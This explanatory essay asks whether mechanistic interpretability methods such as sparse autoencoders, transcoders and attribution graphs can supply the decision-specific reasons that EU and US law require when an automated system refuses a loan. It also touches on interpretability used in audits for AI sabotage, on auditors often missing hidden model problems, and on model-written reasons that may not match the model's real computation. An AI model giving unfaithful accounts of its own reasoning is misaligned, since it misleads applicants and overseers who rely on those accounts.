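# Why mechanistic interpretability cannot yet deliver legally usable explanations of frontier model decisions

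## What explanation laws require a decision-maker to say

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Most people in the field want to understand AI systems or make them safer, but lawyers also hope the work will supply the reasons that people in the European Union and the United States have a right to when certain automated systems decide against them. During training, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually a large language model) acquires rules for reaching results that nobody wrote down. At present, researchers cannot extract reasons from inside the model in a form that a refused applicant or a court could use. The size of the shortfall depends a good deal on what the law requires, which is less than a full account of the model but still demanding.

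Suppose a bank has a frontier model read a loan file containing an application form, payslips, a year of bank statements, a credit report, and a letter explaining a gap in employment. The model recommends refusal, the bank refuses, and the applicant asks why. The model uses two sets of numbers to produce its recommendation. Its weights, fixed in training, determine how it turns any input into output. Its activations are the internal values it computes while processing this file.

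Unless the bank runs the model on its own machines, it has neither. Under EU law, the bank is the deployer, which uses the system to decide about people, and the company that built the model is the provider. The bank does have the file, the recommendation, and whatever the model writes when asked for its reasons. That text reads like an explanation and may be a good one, but it is more output from the same weights and may or may not match the computation that produced the refusal. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. A dispute over a mobile phone contract shows most clearly how much the applicant's legal position depends on it.

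### A contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 15(1)(h) gives a person who faces an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only general information about the system. The Court of Justice of the EU settled most of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

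A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract for 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist in such assessments. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, pleading trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The explanation CK had received consisted of a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

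That ruling became final, and then nothing happened. The company supplied no further information, and the City Council of Vienna, whose job it was to enforce the ruling, took the view that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the City Council's decision in court. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out what exactly the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

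- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK had received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the explanation given to CK was wrong as well as thin. The information she had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the operator had acted on profiling that marked her as unable to pay ten euros a month. Someone who believed the "equal weighting" account would have had nothing to object to, because according to it CK had passed the credit check.

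### "Actually applied"

The Court of Justice of the EU began with the wording of the GDPR, which differs slightly across languages. For "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts use words closer to "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance, while the English and German words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It did much the same with "logic", for which the Czech text uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The judgment's central phrase, the "procedure and principles actually applied", comes from this reading of "logic".

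When a decision rests solely on automated processing, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The Court reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let the person express that view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it (from paragraph 55). It therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and how it came to this result (paragraph 57).

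Under the test in paragraph 58, the organisation responsible for the data, which the GDPR calls the controller, must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to this person's data to obtain this specific result. The word "actually" rules out a justification that could have supported the decision but wasn't the basis for it. It also rules out an accurate account of how such scores are usually produced. The Court applied the test to CK's case in paragraph 65. If the real profiling and the "equal weighting" version gave different results, the company must explain the difference, along with the procedure and principles behind the real profiling.

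In paragraph 59, the judges then ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The Vienna expert's list, with its formula and table of values, would therefore not have been sufficient by itself. For a frontier model assessing the loan file, the closest thing to a formula is its weights, which number at least in the billions, and the closest thing to a description of every step is its activations on that file. Even if the bank could obtain both and sent them to the applicant, it would still be in breach.

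The bank cannot refuse to explain a decision because the model is too complicated, since under paragraph 61 complexity does not relieve the controller of that duty. The same paragraph appears to require, at a minimum, that people be able to understand which of their personal data went into the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the system used the data. The press release is not binding, but it is hard to see how anyone could describe a procedure "actually applied" without some account of how the data were used, and a bare list of the documents the model read would surely not be enough.

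The Court of Justice of the EU drew on regulators' existing guidance about what explanations might suffice. Controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale of a decision or the criteria behind it, with "real, tangible examples", and need not disclose the full algorithm. In paragraph 62, the Court adds that in a profiling case like CK's, the national court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For the loan, it might be that the bank would have approved the applicant with 400 euros more in monthly income.

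A bank can produce such a counterfactual without access to the model's internals, by editing the file, running the model again and comparing the outputs. This weakens the legal case for interpretability research, but it does not show that the law can do without it. The Court wrote only that the national court "could" find a counterfactual sufficient. It was also considering a score computed from set factors, whereas a loan file full of letters and bank statements has no fixed list of things to vary. Paragraph 62 also concerns whether the information is transparent and intelligible, and it leaves the requirement of paragraph 58 in place.

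Suppose a model counted an employment gap against an applicant, but a higher income would have outweighed it. If the decision-maker tells the applicant only that a higher income would have changed the outcome, the statement is true, but the applicant never learns that the gap counted, and the gap may be the only thing in the file worth contesting.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must allow CK to check that it is accurate, because otherwise any company could supply a false one undetected. It received a rather indirect answer. The right to check that personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h) (paragraph 63). The ruling in paragraph 66 gives CK no separate right to test the explanation herself. However, a company that invokes trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which can then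 examine it.

The GDPR also gives a controller one month to answer a request, which it can extend by two more in difficult cases. But the Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the EU Court of Justice was still clarifying what the company had to tell her.

### The American notice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s statute, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. These requirements apply whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model made the decision.

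Under Regulation B, the lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The regulation expressly rejects statements that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not, however, explain how or why a factor counted. If the age of a car was a reason to refuse a loan for it, the notice can simply name the car's age, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment.

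An American applicant gets a short list of factors, while a European one can claim information about procedure and principles. The list is much easier for a bank to provide if it uses a traditional scorecard. Under the method described in the commentary, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. A frontier model that processes the whole file as text assigns no points. The bank can still write "length of employment" on the notice, and this may well be correct, but it has no scores from which to derive that reason.

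The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, took the position in Circular 2022-03 that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The bureau noted in a footnote that techniques for explaining a model's decision after the fact only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The bureau also publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but under Circular 2023-03 a lender may not tick the nearest box when the true reason is not on the list. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit line because of particular purchases must give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

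These circulars would be an awkward thing for an applicant to rely on. They are guidance, and an agency can drop guidance easily: in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at a stroke. But whether or not it still stands behind these two, the duty does not depend on them. It comes from the statute and from Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. (The bureau's 2026 change to Regulation B, which ended liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral rules that weigh more heavily on a protected group, is a separate matter from the notice.)

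From 1 January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 will entitle people to reasons in plain language within 30 days when an automated system decides against them. Federal law already has a similar deadline, but the express plain-language requirement is more of a change because federal notices have to explain so little.

### When a person signs the refusal

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In the loan example, a bank may well have an officer sign each refusal, which could take the decision outside the right. The Court of Justice had already narrowed this exception in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), where it treated producing a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, the bank probably remains covered if the officer almost always follows the model, but might not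 if the officer really weighs the file. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to loosen Article 22 is not law, and the compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) dilutes it, keeping the prohibition with its limited exemptions and relaxing only the test of when automation is necessary for a contract. Negotiations must wait for Parliament's position, due in February 2027 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

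Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation where other EU law does not already provide one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right arises when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III uses include credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

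It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the Omnibus does not change it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classes Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Article 86 could be read as already usable, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III, or as having no effect until December 2027, because no system on the list is legally high-risk before then. The recitals of the Omnibus do not settle the point.

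Another provision favours the later date, at least in practice. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from then on. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) treats this as a grace period for each type and model of system, which lasts as long as the design stays the same. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) On a literal reading, a private bank that already uses a model to assess loan files owes nobody an Article 86 explanation today, and could owe none for years if it left the system unchanged. A system built on a frontier model is unlikely to stay unchanged for that long, because providers replace these models often, but a court would also have to decide when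 a new version amounts to a significant change in design.

### What the bank's explanation would have to be

The laws differ in scope and in date, but what they require of an explanation overlaps enough to fit on one list. No single law imposes every item in full. For the refused loan, the explanation would have to be:

1. **True of this decision.** It gives the reasons on which the model's recommendation actually rested. Both the GDPR and Regulation B require this, and the "equal weighting" account appears to have failed here.
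2. **About this person.** It deals with this applicant's data and this result. A description of how the model handles loan files in general is too little.
3. **Intelligible.** A lay reader can follow it without help, which excludes weights, activations and formulas however accurate they are.
4. **Usable for contesting.** It names the things that the applicant might dispute or correct, such as the reading of the employment gap. European law is more demanding on this than American law, under which a bare factor will do.
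5. **Timely.** It arrives within about a month, for every applicant who has a right to it, and at a cost that a bank can bear on an ordinary loan.
6. **Checkable by someone else.** A regulator, a court or an expert can find out whether the account is true without taking the bank's word for it, or the model's. The legal footing is weakest here, since the Court of Justice gave CK no right to run the check herself.

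## What circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce

A true account of this decision, the first item on that list, would have to come from what the model computed while it processed the loan file. Anyone who runs the model can record all of it, because every activation is a number that software can save. But people can't interpret the raw numbers, and much of mechanistic interpretability consists of methods for making them understandable. The most developed of these methods produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. For a short prompt, this graph can be a good explanation. It would not yet help the refused applicant, largely because of how researchers make it.

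### From a text to the next token

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running total. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

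$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the vector at one token's position after layer $i$, and $r^{(i-1)}$ is the same vector before that layer. The layer's two halves add the other two terms. The attention half adds $a^{(i)}$, which brings in information from other positions, so the vector for "gap" in a loan file can include information from "employment" a few words earlier. The other half, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately and adds $m^{(i)}$. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the running total as a shared memory, because later layers can read what earlier ones have written.

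After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. Software uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A 300-token recommendation takes 300 steps, and each step has its own activations.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

An MLP is made of neurons, units that each compute one number. A typical neuron activates on a mixture of unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a model by working out what each neuron stands for. A neuron that was highly active on the loan file might respond to gaps in employment, cricket scores and closing brackets in computer code, and its activation alone wouldn't show which of these had caused it.

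The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more of these directions than it has dimensions. If only a few concepts matter for any given text, the concepts interfere with one another very little.

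### Sparse autoencoders

If the concepts are directions and not neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to rewrite the model's activations as a short list of active features. Its first half computes

$$f = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The vector $x$ holds the activations at one place in the model. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned numbers with one row per feature. Multiplying by it scores how strongly $x$ points in each feature's direction. The learned offsets shift the input ($b_{\text{pre}}$) and the scores ($b_{\text{enc}}$). The function $g$ is a cut-off that, in its simplest form, sets negative scores to zero. The result, $f$, has one entry per feature. It is much longer than $x$, but nearly all its entries are zero.

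The second half tries to rebuild the original activations from that list, as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$, where $W_{\text{dec}}$ is another learned table. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild $x$ well with thousands of features on at once, too many for anyone to read. If the penalty is too heavy, the list of features leaves out things that the model did represent. Some versions keep only the strongest features. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) found that keeping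 between 32 and 128 worked best, depending on the model.

This training does not require a feature to mean anything to a person. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely, and writes a label for what these seem to have in common. A label such as "unexplained gap in employment" is therefore an interpretation of examples and can be wrong.

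Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, report mistakes of this kind in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They were studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. From text examples alone, they took one feature to stand for sums ending in 5, but it actually detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct this because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they could look at the feature's activity on every one. The same check is not possible for a feature that seems to stand for explanations of employment gaps, because nobody can list every way a letter might explain one.

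A feature can also be narrower than its label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. If features for employment gaps divide the same way, different features could be active for two applicants whom the bank refused for the same reason.

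Even with perfect labels, a sparse autoencoder only lists what the model represented. It might show that the model represented the employment gap while it processed the file, but a model can represent something without using it. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to predict a model's future words from its activations does not show that the model works towards them. A loan applicant needs to know which information affected the decision, and researchers have to intervene in the computation to find that out.

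### Circuits, ablation and patching

The oldest way to find which components of a model matter for a task is to alter them and observe the effect on the output. In ablation, researchers replace one component's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and check whether the output changes. In patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy a component's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second output moves toward the first. The components found to matter, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

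The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, a model with about 117 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it correctly continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, units that each copy information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name. When the researchers ablated the heads in this final group, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying. Ablation can therefore make a component look less important than it was.

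This painstaking work explained one grammatical behavior of a tiny model. According to Uddin and colleagues, the early successes of circuit analysis were all on models with fewer than a billion parameters. A circuit also describes how a model handles a task in general, averaged over many sentences built from a template. A legal explanation has to address the decision about one applicant, and no such template exists for loan files.

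### How researchers make an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are closer to what the law requires, because each one concerns a single prompt. Anthropic published two papers on the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

It relies on transcoders. A transcoder looks much like a sparse autoencoder on paper:

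$$z = g\left(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder in its input and its intended output. The input, $h$, is what one of the model's MLP layers receives. The list $z$ again holds the strength of each feature, mostly zeros, and training again penalises long lists. The output, $\hat{y}$, is computed using the learned tables and offsets and is meant to approximate what the MLP layer would have produced from $h$. Because a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, rather than describing the activations at one point as a sparse autoencoder does, it can stand in for that step.

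Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. This makes the graphs much simpler. In one example, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven successive features that all stood for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into the first layer. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the simpler graph does not show this.

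Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which by itself is a rather poor copy of the original. On an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the copy in two ways. First, they run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's version, and add that difference back as an error term. Second, they hold fixed some scaling factors and the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each other position. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but the error terms supply whatever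 the features missed, so the match doesn't show that the features captured everything.

With so much held fixed, influence becomes simple arithmetic. The strength of the link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target. If a feature for Dallas has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature for Texas (the numbers are made up), it contributes 2. All the contributions to a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its activity before the cut-off.

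Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, far too many to read, so software prunes it to the parts that most influence the output token. At Anthropic's default settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand because none of the several automatic methods they tried was good enough.

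The steps so far describe the corrected copy. In the last step, the researchers return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. This check is coarse because they usually test whole groups at once. The predictions are also much more accurate a few layers after the change than many layers later.

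### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

In the graph, a group of features for Dallas feeds a group for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin". Other links run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. So the model takes the two steps, but it also has something like a memorised shortcut.

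The interventions largely support this. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" changed little, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the prompt with something other than a capital. They also used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

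This is good evidence that the model used the Texas step to reach its answer. But the case was about as favourable as anyone could design, because the researchers knew beforehand which intermediate step to look for, could write a second prompt that differed in one word, and could tell at once whether the new answer made sense.

### What the researcher ends up with

An attribution graph is a diagram that starts at the tokens of the prompt and ends at the candidates for the next token. Between them are the active features, joined by links with numerical strengths. The graph also has error nodes, which represent the error terms. These have links going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to an error node stops there, and nobody can say what the node stands for. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The diagrams with half a dozen boxes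 in the papers are summaries that the researchers drew afterwards, and Lindsey and colleagues call these simplifications "subjectively determined".

Specialists have to interpret the circuits these methods find, and they need practice with the software to do it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for a general audience, reports that this takes a few hours for prompts of tens of words, and that even on these short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

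Researchers often learn nothing useful from an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they warn that the figure is hard to pin down. It is an informal estimate from March 2025, for one team's tools and one model. The bar was also fairly low, since insight meant learning something interesting about how the model worked, and they say that even their successes cover a small part of the mechanism. They also chose their prompts, whereas a bank would owe explanations to applicants it didn't choose, including those whose cases the graphs failed to explain.

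### A graph for the refused loan

No one appears to have published an attribution graph for a credit decision made by a frontier model, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the bank has full access to the model, someone has trained good transcoders for it, and the model's output begins "Recommendation: refuse". The researchers draw the graph for the token "refuse".

At its most useful, an attribution graph might show a strong link from a group of features for the applicant's employment gap to "say refuse", and a weaker link from a group for low income. If researchers then suppressed the employment group in the original model and the output changed to "approve", they would have good grounds for saying that the gap counted against the applicant. An applicant told only that a higher income would have changed the outcome would not learn this.

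However, the graph would probably not explain why the model drew on that passage of the file and not another. Attention selects the passage, and the 2025 method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that are active on whatever follows the letter B. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, which was the main thing to explain. A loan file runs to many pages, and finding the few lines that matter is a large part of the task, so a graph for "refuse" could easily omit how the model found them.

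Each attribution graph also covers only one output token. If the model writes two pages of reasoning before its recommendation, that reasoning will usually have determined the recommendation before the model reaches the word "refuse". The graph for that token would then mostly lead back to the model's own words a few lines above. To find out where those words came from, the researchers would need graphs for earlier tokens, and they would have to guess which ones.

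A graph shows only active features, but sometimes a decision depends on a feature that stayed off because something was missing from the file. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are on by default and switch off when the model recognises the subject of a question. The bank's model may similarly lean towards refusal unless something in the file prevents it. The reason for the refusal would then be whatever failed to activate, and the researchers would have to suspect this already to look for it, for example by comparing the file with that of a similar applicant whom the model approved.

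Error nodes might also be common. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt with jumbled spelling and capital letters, and couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training text. It isn't known whether a year of bank transactions, with its abbreviations and reference numbers, would cause similar trouble. If the payslips are scans, the model also has to read images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that reads images, Gemma-3-4b, which has about 4 billion parameters, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit from the graph.

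The length of the file may be the most basic obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether AI-written code is correct. It skips any prompt longer than 550 characters to keep the tracing manageable, even though its model has only about 2 billion parameters. The applicant's letter about the employment gap alone would exceed this limit. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. At that rate, a file of 20,000 tokens would have about 4.7 million active features before pruning, and the number of possible links between them grows much faster than the file.

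### Larger models and cheaper reading

Some of these limits are already easing. Anthropic released software that draws attribution graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind then jointly replicated and extended the method, and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Researchers can now also trace attention, at least in part, with a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that is available on Neuronpedia (2026).

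Hanna and Ameisen used the public software on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in what they called the largest study of feature circuits in open models. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model had produced either word, and setting them to zero made the model less likely to output "an". The smaller models usually got such cases wrong. Multiplying the activity of the same kind of features by five made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models do much better, so they seem to have had a weak form of the mechanism.

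Arora and colleagues did without transcoders and used single neurons, which most of the field had given up on as too muddled to use. They asked how many neurons it takes to account for a behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 were enough to account almost completely for whether the model matched a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). The model still preferred the right verb when they set every other neuron to its average, but lost that preference when they set the 200 to theirs. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Results on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were consistent with these findings.

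Because neurons are parts of the model itself, using them avoids training a second network and the error nodes that result from copying the model imperfectly. Neurons work better than the superposition account would suggest, although this doesn't mean that each one has a clear meaning. When Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, their software picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 by hand because the descriptions looked meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku, and steering five of the six changed the model's answer. However, one neuron in the "say Austin" group has an automatic description about words ending in "un", which makes sense there only to someone who already knows what the circuit is for. The method still holds attention fixed, and Arora and colleagues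 concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The reading itself has become cheaper. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do the grouping that takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. It cost between 3 and 61 cents, depending on how heavily they had pruned the graph. On 100 questions of the Dallas type, this pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97. By automated measures, its groups were at least as easy to interpret as those made by people. But all of this was on Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to bring out the structure that researchers already know is there. The authors also ran the pipeline on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, each a sentence or two long, and had another model pick the ten most promising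 graphs for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. That is reasonable for a search tool, which can discard whatever it doesn't understand. (Other researchers skip the graph and train models to translate activations directly into sentences.)

Uddin and colleagues report circuits for models up to the size of Llama-70B, the largest in this group of studies, on tasks such as modular arithmetic, sorting five numbers and identifying what a pronoun refers to. On modular arithmetic, circuits of 49 to 347 nodes kept up to 91% of the full model's accuracy. Their analysis leaves out attention heads, and they are unsure whether anyone can interpret a circuit of more than a few hundred nodes. Their claim that earlier methods fail above 2 billion parameters is also hard to reconcile with the results on Haiku and on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, so the Llama-70B result needs replication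 before anyone relies heavily on it.

Developers can apply these methods to their own frontier models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment, the part of its testing that looks for behaviour such as sabotage. A developer's staff can learn a good deal from a partial graph because they know the model well, can run as many follow-up experiments as they like, and don't have to explain the result to the person whose loan the bank refused.

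## The view that better tools will close the gap

Many of these obstacles look like ones that engineers will eventually remove. In 2022 a research team needed painstaking manual work to explain how a small model finishes one type of sentence. By 2026 software could group and label the parts of an attribution graph largely by itself. People who expect interpretability to supply legal reasons usually cite changes like this. They accept that the graphs cover too little, take too long to read and make sense only to experts, but see these as engineering problems that are already shrinking.

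Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known statement of this view in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that the inability to see inside models is "literally a legal blocker" for some uses, and gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar position in its 2022 circular.

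Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. He expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand. He would still "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models, like an "MRI for AI". Anthropic also aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

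The longer forecast is for 2030 to 2035, so nothing that has happened by late 2026 can refute it. The 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met. Anthropic now uses interpretability in its audits of new models, but in a test with a known answer, an auditor using its newest tool still fails to find that answer most of the time.

Neither target is quite what a refused applicant needs. Amodei's scan would check a whole model for tendencies such as lying, and a bank whose model passed could still have no reasons to give in a refusal letter. He seems to expect the same research to serve both purposes, since he says Anthropic will try to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain decisions. This is plausible for tools that show what a model computes on a particular input, and the two developments that best support him are both of that kind.

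### Describing attribution graphs automatically

When researchers traced the Dallas circuit in single neurons, they picked out the meaningful ones by hand. In April 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated most of the work that follows the tracing. Their software first gives every neuron in the circuit an attribution profile, which has two parts:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m \, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

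Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the model's score for a possible next token $j$. The first part estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each possible next token. On the loan file, a neuron might get most of its activation from "gap" and "employment" and raise the score of "refuse".

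Researchers used to label a neuron mainly from the text around where it was active. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B this works well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the eight preceding tokens explain less and less of a neuron's activity. That matters for a loan file, where a date on one page may make sense only alongside a letter several pages earlier.

The software then clusters neurons with similar profiles. Neurons must match in both what they respond to and how they affect the output, so those that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions mostly stay apart. Neurons that make an employment gap count against an applicant should therefore not be grouped with neurons that make the model excuse it.

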